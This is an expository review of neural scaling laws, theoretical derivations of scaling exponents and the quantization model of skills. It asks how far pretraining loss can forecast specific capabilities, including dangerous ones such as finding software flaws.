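# Predicting specific AI capabilities from pretraining loss: theories, forecasting methods and their limits

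## Scaling laws and what a loss figure hides

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers can now forecast how well a model far larger than any they have trained will predict unseen text, in good cases to within one percent. They use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate prediction error to the size of the network, the amount of training text and the computation used. No comparably accurate formula exists for predicting what the model will be able to do after training, such as prove a theorem, write working software or find a security flaw in someone else's software. Machine-learning researchers, and more recently people who write safety rules for AI, have tried to predict such abilities from forecasts of prediction error. Some start from theories of how networks learn skills and others from the benchmark scores of existing models, and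 they disagree about how much can be inferred from prediction error.

### Predicting the next token

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and its web text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. At every position in a document, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that actually came next more probable. A large training run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

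The penalty at a single position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 90 percent costs 0.11, one of 50 percent costs 0.69, and one of 1 percent costs 4.6. The unit is the nat. Averaging the penalty over T tokens of text gives the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

"Pretraining loss" means this average, in nats per token, on text the developers kept out of the training data. Lower is better, and guessing uniformly at random among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, so log-perplexity is the same as the loss. A loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of about 7, the same uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

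Loss can never fall to zero because text is partly random. For example, no reader can be sure what name a novelist will give a new character. The loss that a perfect predictor would still have is called the irreducible loss, and any loss a real model has above that is the reducible loss. Measured loss also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text and which text the developers held out for evaluation, so a loss of 1.9 from one laboratory may not be comparable to a loss of 2.1 from another.

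Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. One example is the largest model in Delphi, an open suite from the Marin project. Marin's *About Delphi* lists 25 billion parameters, about 628 billion training tokens, and no instruction tuning or safety training. Post-training is any later training, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. The assistants most people use have been post-trained, but a scaling law for pretraining loss describes only the base model.

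### From compute to loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law in each of three resources (parameters, data and compute), as long as the other two weren't bottlenecks. Under a power law, multiplying a resource by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters, for instance, multiplied the loss by about 0.95. They saw no flattening in the range they tested, but noted that loss must eventually level off because language is partly random. They advised spending most of any extra compute on bigger networks and comparatively little on more text.

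Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached different advice from more than 400 training runs: parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier training schedule, which was the same length for every model and so made training on less data look worse than it was. As a test they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the compute budget of an earlier model called Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. The formula they fitted has since become the standard one:

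L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss.
- A/N^a is the loss due to the limited size of the network, which would remain even after perfect training.
- B/D^b is the loss due to limited training, on a finite sample of text and for a finite number of steps.
- A and B are constants that set the size of those two terms.
- The powers a and b are the scaling exponents, which say how fast each term shrinks.

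Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters removes about 21 percent of the parameter term, and doubling the tokens removes about 18 percent of the data term. For Chinchilla, the parameter term is 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.08, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.16. Adding E gives a loss of about 1.94 nats. By this estimate, nearly nine tenths of the loss is randomness in the text, and the reducible remainder, about 0.25 nats, is the gap between Chinchilla and a perfect predictor.

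The quarter of a nat is less solid than the 1.94. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of the runs from the colours of a published scatter plot and fitted the same formula again. The original constants did not match the data well. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had done some of the damage, and the fitting software had also stopped too early, which one of the original authors later confirmed. The old constants implied an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20; the refit implies about 20. Applied to Chinchilla, the different constants give:

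| Constants | E | Parameter term | Data term | Total loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 | 0.23 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 | 0.16 |

The totals stay within 3 percent of one another while the reducible part shrinks by more than a third. Changing the formula matters even more. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, fitted two formulas to the same set of runs. Hoffmann's formula gave an irreducible loss of 1.42. A version from *Skaling* (2026), which raises the sum of the parameter and data terms to a further power and so lets them interact, gave 1.03. It also predicted the loss of a larger model, left out of the fit, with about a third of the error of Hoffmann's formula.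 Nobody observes the irreducible loss directly, so a claim that a model is within a quarter of a nat of it depends largely on the choice of formula.

Forecasts of the total loss have a good record, though. Marin registered a forecast in advance for the largest Delphi run, which used 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2 percent of its final loss. *Meta Models* (2026) compared the team's forecasts with results on Paloma, a collection of held-out text from many sources, and found an average miss of 0.0182 nats over seven runs. A plain fit of Hoffmann's formula missed by 0.149, so much of the accuracy depends on how the forecast is made. Forecasting from very small models can require an extensive search of training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) could see no scaling law when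 they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Hoffmann's formula also assumes fresh text, and its penalty for having too little is the same at every model size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that when developers train repeatedly on a limited supply, the penalty grows with the size of the model.

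### A rare skill in the average

Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it lowers a model's loss on those tokens by 5 nats. That multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 148, enough to raise it from 0.5 percent to 74 percent. The average loss across all tokens falls by only 0.000005 nats.

By Hoffmann's constants, about 150 million extra tokens, roughly 0.01% of Chinchilla's training text, would have lowered its loss by the same amount. The change is also far smaller than the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameter values and the order of the training text. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a model of about 50 million parameters with five seeds and measured a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats in the final loss, which is 540 times the effect of the rare skill. *Pre-training under infinite compute*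 (2025) reports 0.0082 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on little data, and Kaplan and colleagues put the variation at roughly 0.02. These models are small by current standards, and the variation may well shrink as models grow, but it would have to shrink several hundredfold before the skill's effect became visible. The average error of the Delphi forecasts on Paloma is also about 3,600 times that effect.

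Even if training were perfectly repeatable, a loss drop of 0.000005 nats would not show which skill the model had just acquired, because a reducible loss of 0.25 nats could be made up of 50,000 skills that each lower the loss by that amount.

The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and skills that matter on a large share of tokens, such as basic grammar, do move the average. A rare skill can still be detected in the model's predictions for individual tokens, even though averaging hides it. The held-out text that Ajroldi and colleagues used has 838 million tokens, so a one-in-a-million skill would come up more than 800 times in it. An improvement of 5 nats on those tokens would be unmistakable to anyone who knew which tokens to check. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) supports this, since a forecaster that works from the probabilities of individual tokens can use information that the average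 loss discards.

Xu and colleagues trained two models of 1.4 billion parameters on the same text, giving one of them the additional task of predicting tokens after random gaps in the input. The added task lowered the average loss by 0.03 nats, from 3.347 to 3.317. On 10 million tokens of held-out text, the model trained with it was better by at least 1 nat on 6.6 percent of tokens and worse by at least 1 nat on 5.4 percent. The average changed by less than one percent, while the loss on about one token in eight changed by at least 1 nat. Some of these changes would presumably also appear between two runs of the same recipe, so they are not a count of skills gained and lost.

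### From loss to danger

A downstream capability is success at a specific task, as opposed to predicting text in general. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. How closely loss tracks downstream capability depends heavily on which models are compared. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 models by their loss on general web text and compared that order with the models' rankings on six hard tests of science, mathematics, programming and professional knowledge. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. The comparison is harsh because the models came from six families and had gone through six kinds of post-training.

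Lourie and colleagues rely on a more encouraging result from earlier work: when the pretraining data stay the same, models with equal perplexity have matching capabilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. A developer who scales up one recipe on one body of text can therefore infer capabilities from loss much more reliably than an outsider who compares different companies' models. However, the developer still learns only that two models with the same loss will be alike. Before a frontier run, nobody has yet trained a model to the loss in question, so there is nothing to compare the new one with.

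This concern is greatest for emergent capabilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones, often over a narrow range of scale. Kaplan and colleagues raised the possibility in 2020, comparing loss to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which technologies are behind it. Marin reports, for example, that Delphi models below about 10^21 FLOP score close to chance on the benchmarks even as the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps reflect sudden changes in the models or only the way the tests are scored.

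A forecast that starts from a planned amount of compute and ends with a warning about danger has to pass through several steps:

1. **Compute to loss.** Scaling laws do this well, provided that the recipe stays the same and the developers have tuned their small runs carefully.
2. **Loss to skills.** The average does not identify which skills a model has, so this step needs a theory of the order in which networks learn them, or else a loss measured on better-chosen text.
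3. **Skills to test scores.** A test question may call for several skills at once and give no credit for having most of them. Post-training can also change the score without any further pretraining.
4. **Test scores to real-world danger.** A model that answers examination questions about viruses does not thereby enable anyone to make one. That also depends on the user's own knowledge, equipment and time, and on the safeguards around the model.

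An error at any step carries into later steps. Legal compute thresholds, which apply a rule to every model trained with more than a set number of FLOP, link the beginning of this chain directly to the end.

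## Derivations of scaling exponents

A fitted scaling law doesn't explain why loss follows a power law, or why Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for parameters is 0.34. Since 2020, researchers, many of them physicists, have derived power laws from simplified models of the data or the network. The derivations below don't refer to skills. Each gives a formula for the scaling exponent, and some of these formulas agree well with measurements.

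### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the idea that data vary in far fewer ways than their raw size suggests. A photograph of a cup on a turntable has thousands of pixels, but if only the turntable moves, a single number (the angle) determines the whole picture. The number of such independent directions is the intrinsic dimension, d, and the surface that the data trace out is the data manifold. Sharma and Kaplan assume that a trained network maps its inputs onto a manifold of this kind, that the correct output varies smoothly along it, and that training data are effectively unlimited. The derivation then takes four steps:

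1. Cut the manifold into cells with sides of length s. In d dimensions this takes about 1/s^d cells. Each cell needs parameters of its own, so the number of parameters N grows as 1/s^d.
2. Inside each cell, the network approximates the correct output with a flat piece, as networks built from the common ReLU unit do. The error of a flat approximation to a smooth curve is proportional to s^2.
3. Cross-entropy loss, like squared error, grows as the square of a small error, so the reducible loss is proportional to s^4.
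4. Since s shrinks as 1/N^(1/d), the reducible loss falls as 1/N^(4/d).

The exponent is therefore 4/d. Halving the size of the cells takes 2^d times as many parameters. This would explain why language models improve so slowly with size and why the trend continues over so many orders of magnitude. Strictly, 4/d is a lower limit, because loss can fall faster if the function being learned has some simple structure.

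The formula worked well when experimenters controlled the dimension by training networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 inputs. In these experiments, 4 divided by the measured exponent was close to the measured dimension. Small image classifiers also agreed with the formula. Language models fit it less well. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, while the internal activations of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters had a dimension of at least 90. These values satisfy the inequality but are far from equality. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, the dimension was only about 7, and Sharma and Kaplan concluded that one number may not describe text well. The implied dimension also depends on the fit. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34, which applies to the loss above an irreducible part, implies a dimension of about 12.

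In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to training data. As the number of examples D grows, the distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as 1/D^(1/d), so the exponent for data is again inversely proportional to the dimension d. They call this scaling resolution-limited, and it applies when the other resource, in this case model size, is abundant.

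When either the dataset or the model grows while the other stays fixed and scarce, the loss levels off at a plateau. Bahri and colleagues call the approach to that plateau variance-limited. A finite training set of size D shifts the trained network by a random amount whose variance is proportional to 1/D. If the loss depends smoothly on such shifts, its distance from the plateau also shrinks as 1/D. The same reasoning gives 1/width for very wide networks, where width is the number of units in a layer. The exponent is 1 regardless of the data, and Bahri and colleagues measured values close to 1 across a range of small networks and datasets.

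*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that these two scaling regimes are not separate phases of training. In the linear models it analyses, the scarce resource always has the data-dependent exponent, while the abundant one has an exponent of 1. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers resolution-limited scaling the better guide to future models because frontier developers increase both resources together.

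### Strong and weak patterns

A second family of theories uses models simple enough to solve exactly. A random-feature model computes many random quantities, called features, from its input, and training adjusts only how much each feature contributes to the output.

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, describe a dataset by its spectrum, a list of how much the data vary along each of many independent directions, from the largest variance to the smallest. In small photographs and in Wikipedia text converted to vectors, they found that the variance along the i-th direction falls roughly as 1/i^(1+α). A model with N features and D examples can learn about the first k directions, where k is the smaller of N and D. Its loss comes from all the directions it has missed:

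sum over i > k of 1/i^(1+α) ≈ 1/(α × k^α)

The loss therefore falls with the same exponent, α, in both parameters and data. Whichever resource is smaller sets the limit, so the two should grow in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended based on experiments. The formula closely matches simulations of the model, but this agreement tests the mathematics more than its application to language models.

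Maloney and colleagues also found a point at which the power law ends. Their artificial data have a finite number of underlying directions, and once the model has enough features and there are as many examples as directions, the loss drops abruptly (to zero if the data contain no noise). The number of directions is independent of α, so the slope of the curve can't be used to predict where the power law ends, and nobody knows the corresponding number for text.

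*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) adds training time and describes the data and the task with separate exponents. In its model, the strength of the k-th feature in the data falls as 1/k^q, and the share of the correct answer that depends on that feature falls as 1/k^p. Except for very easy tasks, the loss scales with both data and model size with exponent p − 1. The exponent for training time is (p − 1)/q, because the k-th feature takes a time proportional to k^q to learn. Two tasks that draw on the same features can therefore improve at different rates. For example, halving the loss takes four times as much data when p = 1.5 but twice as much when p = 2.

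They tested this on image networks trained to tell animate from inanimate objects. In the untrained networks, they measured q at about 2.0 and p − 1 at about 0.15, which predicts that loss falls with compute at an exponent of (p − 1)/(1 + q) = 0.15/(1 + 2.0) = 0.05. Networks restricted to their initial features matched this prediction. Ordinary networks, which change their features as they learn, improved substantially faster. Language models also learn features, so an exponent calculated from fixed features could be quite inaccurate for them.

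### Memorizing rare items

The model in Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, has no geometry and hardly any learning. Each training example is one item from an endless list, together with its label. The learner stores every item it sees and makes an error only when it meets a new one. If item i has probability θ_i, the expected error after n examples is

sum over i of θ_i × (1 − θ_i)^n

which is the chance that the next item is i, times the chance that i has not yet appeared, added up over all items.

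Suppose item frequencies follow Zipf's law, as word counts often do, so that the i-th most frequent item has probability proportional to 1/i^(1+z). After n examples, the learner has almost certainly seen the items with probability well above 1/n and missed nearly all of those well below it. The boundary is at rank n^(1/(1+z)), approximately. The items beyond rank k have total probability proportional to 1/k^z, so the error falls as 1/n^(z/(1+z)). The exponent is 0.5 for z = 1 and 0.09 for z = 0.1.

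The derivation was meant to explain small exponents. A model with a fixed, finite number of parameters typically gives an exponent of 1/2 or 1, well above what researchers measure in large networks, and Hutter conjectures that only data of unbounded complexity can produce the smaller values. Under other frequency distributions, the error falls exponentially if the items are finite in number and equally common, and follows a power law with exponent 1 if the frequencies themselves fall exponentially. For the words of one book, where z is close to 0, the curve followed a power law only roughly, then fell faster as new words ran out.

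Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as an account of deep learning and does not know whether the formula holds outside it. The model's learner never generalizes from one item to another, and this omission can change the shape of the learning curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) illustrates this with data generated by nested rules, somewhat like a grammar. When a network has to infer the rules, its learning curve is S-shaped, and the amount of data needed to reach the steep part grows exponentially with the number of levels of nesting. The next section covers the quantization model, which keeps Zipf's law but replaces Hutter's items with skills.

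### Overlapping representations

Language models represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and an unknown number of concepts, as vectors of at most a few thousand numbers. They can do this through superposition, storing more features than there are dimensions by letting the vectors overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how superposition affects the loss in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They trained a small network to compress up to 10,240 features into m dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled how much the features overlapped with a training setting called weight decay.

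With weak superposition, the network stored the most frequent features without interference and dropped the rest. Its loss was proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, as in Hutter's model, the loss falls as 1/m^z, the same form as in the random-feature models.

With strong superposition, the network stored every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. When many vectors share m dimensions, geometry keeps their squared overlap at about 1/m or higher, and the loss also fell as 1/m. This scaling held for a wide range of frequency distributions, including some that are not power laws. The exponent rose above 1, to roughly 2z, only when frequencies fell steeply (z above about 0.5).

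Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps between token vectors shrank roughly as 1/m, and the loss fell as a power of width with exponent 0.91 ± 0.04. The Chinchilla models gave 0.88 ± 0.06, after a conversion from parameters to width. Token frequencies in text have a z close to 0, for which weak superposition predicts almost no benefit from added width, so the measurements clearly favour strong superposition. They are not conclusive, since both exponents lie about two error margins below the predicted value of 1. The theory also covers only the loss from imperfect representation. Liu and colleagues had to assume that the loss from limited depth shrinks in a similar way, and they did not study scaling with data.

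### Correlations in text

The most direct link between text and an exponent comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*. They consider models limited only by data, and argue that more text mainly lets a model use a longer stretch of context:

1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as 1/n^β.
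2. In a sample of D tokens, random noise in these correlations has a size of about 1/√D, so a model can detect only the links stronger than that. The longest usable distance therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)).
3. Knowing the previous n tokens reduces the uncertainty about the next one. What remains above the irreducible loss falls as 1/n^γ.
4. If the model quickly learns everything within its usable distance, the reducible loss comes from the context beyond it. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives an exponent of γ/(2β).

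They measured both quantities on two collections of text and compared the predicted exponents with those of small transformers trained from scratch. For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, giving a predicted exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the values were 0.265 and 0.94, giving 0.141. Exponents fitted directly to the loss curves agreed with these predictions within their uncertainties over most of the range. In a stricter test, they rescaled the loss curves for different context lengths using γ and β, and the curves largely merged into one, as the theory implies they should.

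Cagnetta and colleagues did not fit any part of the prediction to the scaling curve, but the prediction does depend on trained models as well as text. They estimated γ from the models' losses because counting word sequences is infeasible at these lengths, though several architectures gave consistent values. They also compared the prediction with the raw loss, without subtracting an irreducible part, so 0.141 is not directly comparable with Hoffmann's data exponent of 0.28.

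The usable distance in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens. In WikiText, the correlations start to fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the published β describes the shorter distances. Under the theory's formula, the exponent could therefore change once a model has enough data to use more distant tokens. Nobody has tested the theory at the scale of frontier models, which train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. Power-law loss may also not require power laws in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026), which reports power-law loss on artificial data with no explicit power law, such as random walks on graphs.

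### One exponent, several mechanisms

Suppose a developer measures a data exponent of 0.28, the value that Hoffmann and colleagues published. Each theory that covers data can accommodate it:

| Theory | What 0.28 would imply | What more data would add |
|---|---|---|
| Data manifold (Bahri and colleagues) | An intrinsic dimension of about 14 | Finer resolution everywhere |
| Spectrum (Maloney and colleagues) | Variances that fall as 1/i^1.28 | Weaker patterns |
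| Memorization (Hutter) | Frequencies that fall as 1/i^1.39 | Rarer items |
| Language statistics (Cagnetta and colleagues) | γ equal to 0.56 times β | Longer usable context |

Some of this agreement arises because two accounts describe the same mechanism. In simulated data, Maloney and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension is inversely proportional to the exponent of the spectrum. Other accounts conflict. In Hutter's model, a half-trained learner has learned common items perfectly and rare ones not at all, whereas on the manifold account it has learned everything approximately. The two forms of superposition differ in the same way. In one, a rare feature is missing until the network is wide enough, while in the other it is present from early on and gradually becomes less noisy. These differences lead to opposite forecasts of how a rare and dangerous ability would develop.

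The exponent for width is ambiguous in the same way. Strong superposition predicts an exponent of 1 because of how vectors pack together, and variance-limited scaling predicts 1 because random errors average out. Researchers nonetheless infer mechanisms from exponents. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports an exponent of about 1 for model size in a family of chemistry models, from which it infers variance-limited scaling, and an exponent of 0.54 for data, from which it infers a data manifold of at least 7.4 dimensions. Hutter's formula would also give 0.54 if the frequency of the i-th most common item fell as 1/i^2.17. Choosing between these two explanations of the data exponent would require a separate measurement, such as the dimension of the models' activations.

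Even if one theory were known to be right, its exponent would not identify what a model had learned. Hutter's error formula depends only on the list of frequencies, so the learning curve would be the same if an item about poetry and an item about software flaws swapped frequencies. Experiments also suggest this. When Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 categories of an image dataset into fewer, broader ones, performance changed but the exponent did not visibly change. Sharma and Kaplan trained networks on the sum of two unrelated functions, one with three inputs and one with six. The exponent matched that of the six-input function alone, so the overall curve did not show how quickly the networks had learned the easier, three-input function.

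To say anything about one task, each theory would need further information:

- **Data manifold:** the dimension of the part of the data that matters for the task, and how fine the resolution must be before answers come out right.
- **Spectrum:** the task's own exponent, p in Bordelon and colleagues' model. They could measure it because they had labelled examples of the task, and it would also be necessary to know how the features change during training.
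- **Superposition:** which other features interfere with those the task uses, how often they are active together, and how much interference the answer can tolerate. Liu and colleagues suggest that models with equal loss but different degrees of superposition might differ in reasoning, or in how well they respond to reinforcement learning.
- **Language statistics:** how far back in the text the necessary information lies. With the β of TinyStories, doubling the usable distance takes about 3.4 times as much data. Many unrelated tasks need the same distance, though, and the theory treats them all alike.
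- **Memorization:** how often the relevant item occurs. An item that makes up one example in a million has a 63 percent chance of having appeared after a million examples, and a 95 percent chance after three million.

Hutter's model needs the least information, only an item's frequency in the training data, to predict the point in training by which the learner will probably know that item. But finding a flaw in unfamiliar software is not a single item with a single label, and it is unclear which training examples a forecaster should count.

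## The quantization model of skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replace Hutter's memorized items with skills that a network can reuse, such as recalling a fact or carrying out an algorithm. They call each indivisible piece of knowledge or skill a quantum (plural quanta), after the packets of energy in Max Planck's physics. Their theory has three hypotheses:

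1. Predicting text breaks down into a countable list of quanta. A network has either learned a given quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first. A larger model therefore has all the quanta of a smaller one, plus some from further down the list.
3. The frequency with which prediction uses each quantum follows a power law down the list.

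If these hypotheses hold, a smooth loss curve is the average of many sudden gains. Models would also learn skills in a fixed order, so a developer could in principle forecast when a model will acquire each one.

### From use frequencies to exponents

Number the quanta from the most to the least used. The probability that predicting a random token uses the k-th quantum is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

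where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Assume for simplicity that each token depends on exactly one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a, whichever quantum it is. A network with the first n quanta then has a loss of a on the tokens that use them and b on all the others. Its reducible loss is

(b − a) × (sum over k > n of p_k) ≈ (b − a) / (α × ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

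so it falls as a power law in the number of quanta, with exponent α. Michaud and colleagues also tried other assumptions, for instance that learning a rarer quantum saves more loss per token, and still got a power law, at most with a small logarithmic correction.

Two further assumptions connect quanta to resources:

- **Parameters:** every quantum takes up C parameters. A network with N parameters then has room for N/C quanta, and its reducible loss falls as 1/N^α.
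- **Data:** learning a quantum takes τ training examples that use it. A sample of D tokens contains about D × p_k of these, so the last quantum learned is the one for which D × p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as 1/D^(α/(α+1)).

The data exponent is the same as in Hutter's model, where the learner needs only one example of each item. The exponent also applies to single-pass training if the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k.

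Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 for one family of language models. At that value, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many quanta, which requires about 4,200 times as many parameters or about 8,500 times as much data. These multiples are large because rare quanta account for much of the text. The most used quantum would be needed for about 8 percent of tokens, but after the network had learned the first million quanta, about 30 percent of tokens would still depend on one it had not learned.

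These figures are very sensitive to the exponent. The exponent of 0.083, like Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076, describes how the whole loss falls, with no irreducible part subtracted. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 applies only to the reducible part, and with it, halving the reducible loss takes about 8 times as many quanta.

### A task made of 500 skills

To test whether trained networks can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built multitask sparse parity, a task whose skills they knew in advance. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is on, and it indicates which of 500 subtasks to perform. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among the other 100 bits, and the correct answer depends on whether an odd or even number of those three bits are on. The network has to learn each subtask's three positions from examples.

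They set α to 0.4, so the frequency of the i-th subtask was proportional to 1/i^1.4. The most common subtask made up about 35 percent of the examples, and the rarest about one in 17,000. They then trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units on datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

The total loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, and the networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Networks failed at each subtask below an approximate size and succeeded above it, and the same was true of the amount of data.

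The exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. Learning time grew only as 1/p^0.81, so the rare subtasks took less extra time than expected. When they varied α, the parameter exponent was lower than predicted at small α and higher at large α. The data exponent was well above the prediction at small α. They attribute this to stopping each run when its average loss was lowest, before the network had learned some of the rare subtasks. With those subtasks included, the number learned grew with data approximately as predicted.

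The experiment shows that separate skills with power-law frequencies can produce a smooth scaling law. It's weaker evidence that networks generally learn skills suddenly, because parity favours sudden learning: knowing two of the three relevant bits gives no information about the answer. The experimenters also built the separate skills into the data, and ordinary text may not divide into skills so neatly.

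### Looking for quanta in Pythia

Michaud and colleagues looked for evidence in real text using Pythia, a suite of open models that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens each. They recorded the loss of seven models on each of about 10 million held-out tokens. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that convert tokens to vectors. The researchers estimated the exponent of 0.083 from the average losses of the six smaller models, excluding the largest, which didn't fit the trend.

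On the parity task, the loss on a subtask is either high or close to zero. The Pythia losses did not fall into two such groups. Losses near zero were the most common and became more common as models grew, but tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats contributed most of the average loss.

For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, as expected if a single quantum is responsible, but for most it fell at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on many. Polygenic tokens reconcile the theory with gradual improvement, but they also make it hard to refute, since enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues say that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything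 a model learns is discrete. They also had only one training run at each size, so even a sharp drop could be random variation between runs.

They also tried to identify quanta automatically. The gradient for a token is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how changing each parameter would change the loss on that token. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model is probably using the same internal machinery to predict them. The method has three steps:

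1. Choose 10,000 tokens that the model already predicts with a loss below 0.1 nats, leaving out those that it could simply copy from earlier in the passage.
2. Compute the gradient for each token and compare every pair.
3. Sort the tokens into clusters with similar gradients. Each cluster is a candidate quantum.

This takes a lot of compute, so they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model and to a small model trained on TinyStories. Many, but not all, of the clusters made sense. One Pythia cluster contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence, and a TinyStories cluster contained the commas after opening phrases such as "One day". Most clusters consisted of a single repeated token, usually predicted for the same reason.

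If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should follow the power law of use frequencies. An α of 0.083 implies that the size of the k-th largest cluster falls as 1/k^1.08. The measured sizes fell roughly as 1/k^1.24 between the 100th and the 1,000th cluster. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in the measured exponent at 0.2 or more and concluded that the two exponents were compatible. But exponents from 1.04 to 1.44 allow any α from 0.04 to 0.44, so halving the reducible loss could take anywhere from 5 times to more than 30 million times as many quanta. The method also gave an exponent of about 1.1 on the parity task, where the true value was 1.4, so the clusters are more convincing as examples of skills than as a measurement of how often text uses them.

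### When a named skill should appear

The same assumptions give a rule for a single skill. A network learns the k-th quantum once it has enough of both resources:

N ≥ C × k and D ≥ τ / p_k

With α = 0.083, a skill that helps to predict one token in a million would be roughly the 33,000th quantum. A skill ten times rarer would be about 8.4 times further down the list, so it needs ten times as much data and about 8.4 times as many parameters. Nobody knows C or τ for language models, but researchers could estimate them from smaller models. For example, if the one-in-a-million skill appeared after 10 billion tokens, τ would be 10,000, and the rarer skill should appear after 100 billion tokens if the network was large enough.

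*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) relaxes the assumption that all skills are equally difficult by giving each task k its own data threshold, T_k, and its own parameter requirement. The task becomes learnable when D ≥ T_k/p_k, and the network allocates its parameters to the learnable tasks in order of frequency until it runs out. A skill that needs few parameters may therefore still require a large network, because every more frequent skill gets its parameters first.

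This rule is close to what a developer would want before a large training run. Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could use it if they could estimate how often a skill would help predict the training text. They would need either that frequency or the skill's rank, and neither is easy to get before training.

To estimate how often a skill helps with prediction, a forecaster would have to recognize the tokens it helps predict without having a model that possesses the skill. Counting documents on a subject would not be enough. A training set may contain thousands of reports about software flaws, but a model can predict most of their words from vocabulary and style. In those reports, the ability to find a flaw helps only with particular tokens, such as the corrected line in a patch, though it may also help with ordinary code that never mentions security.

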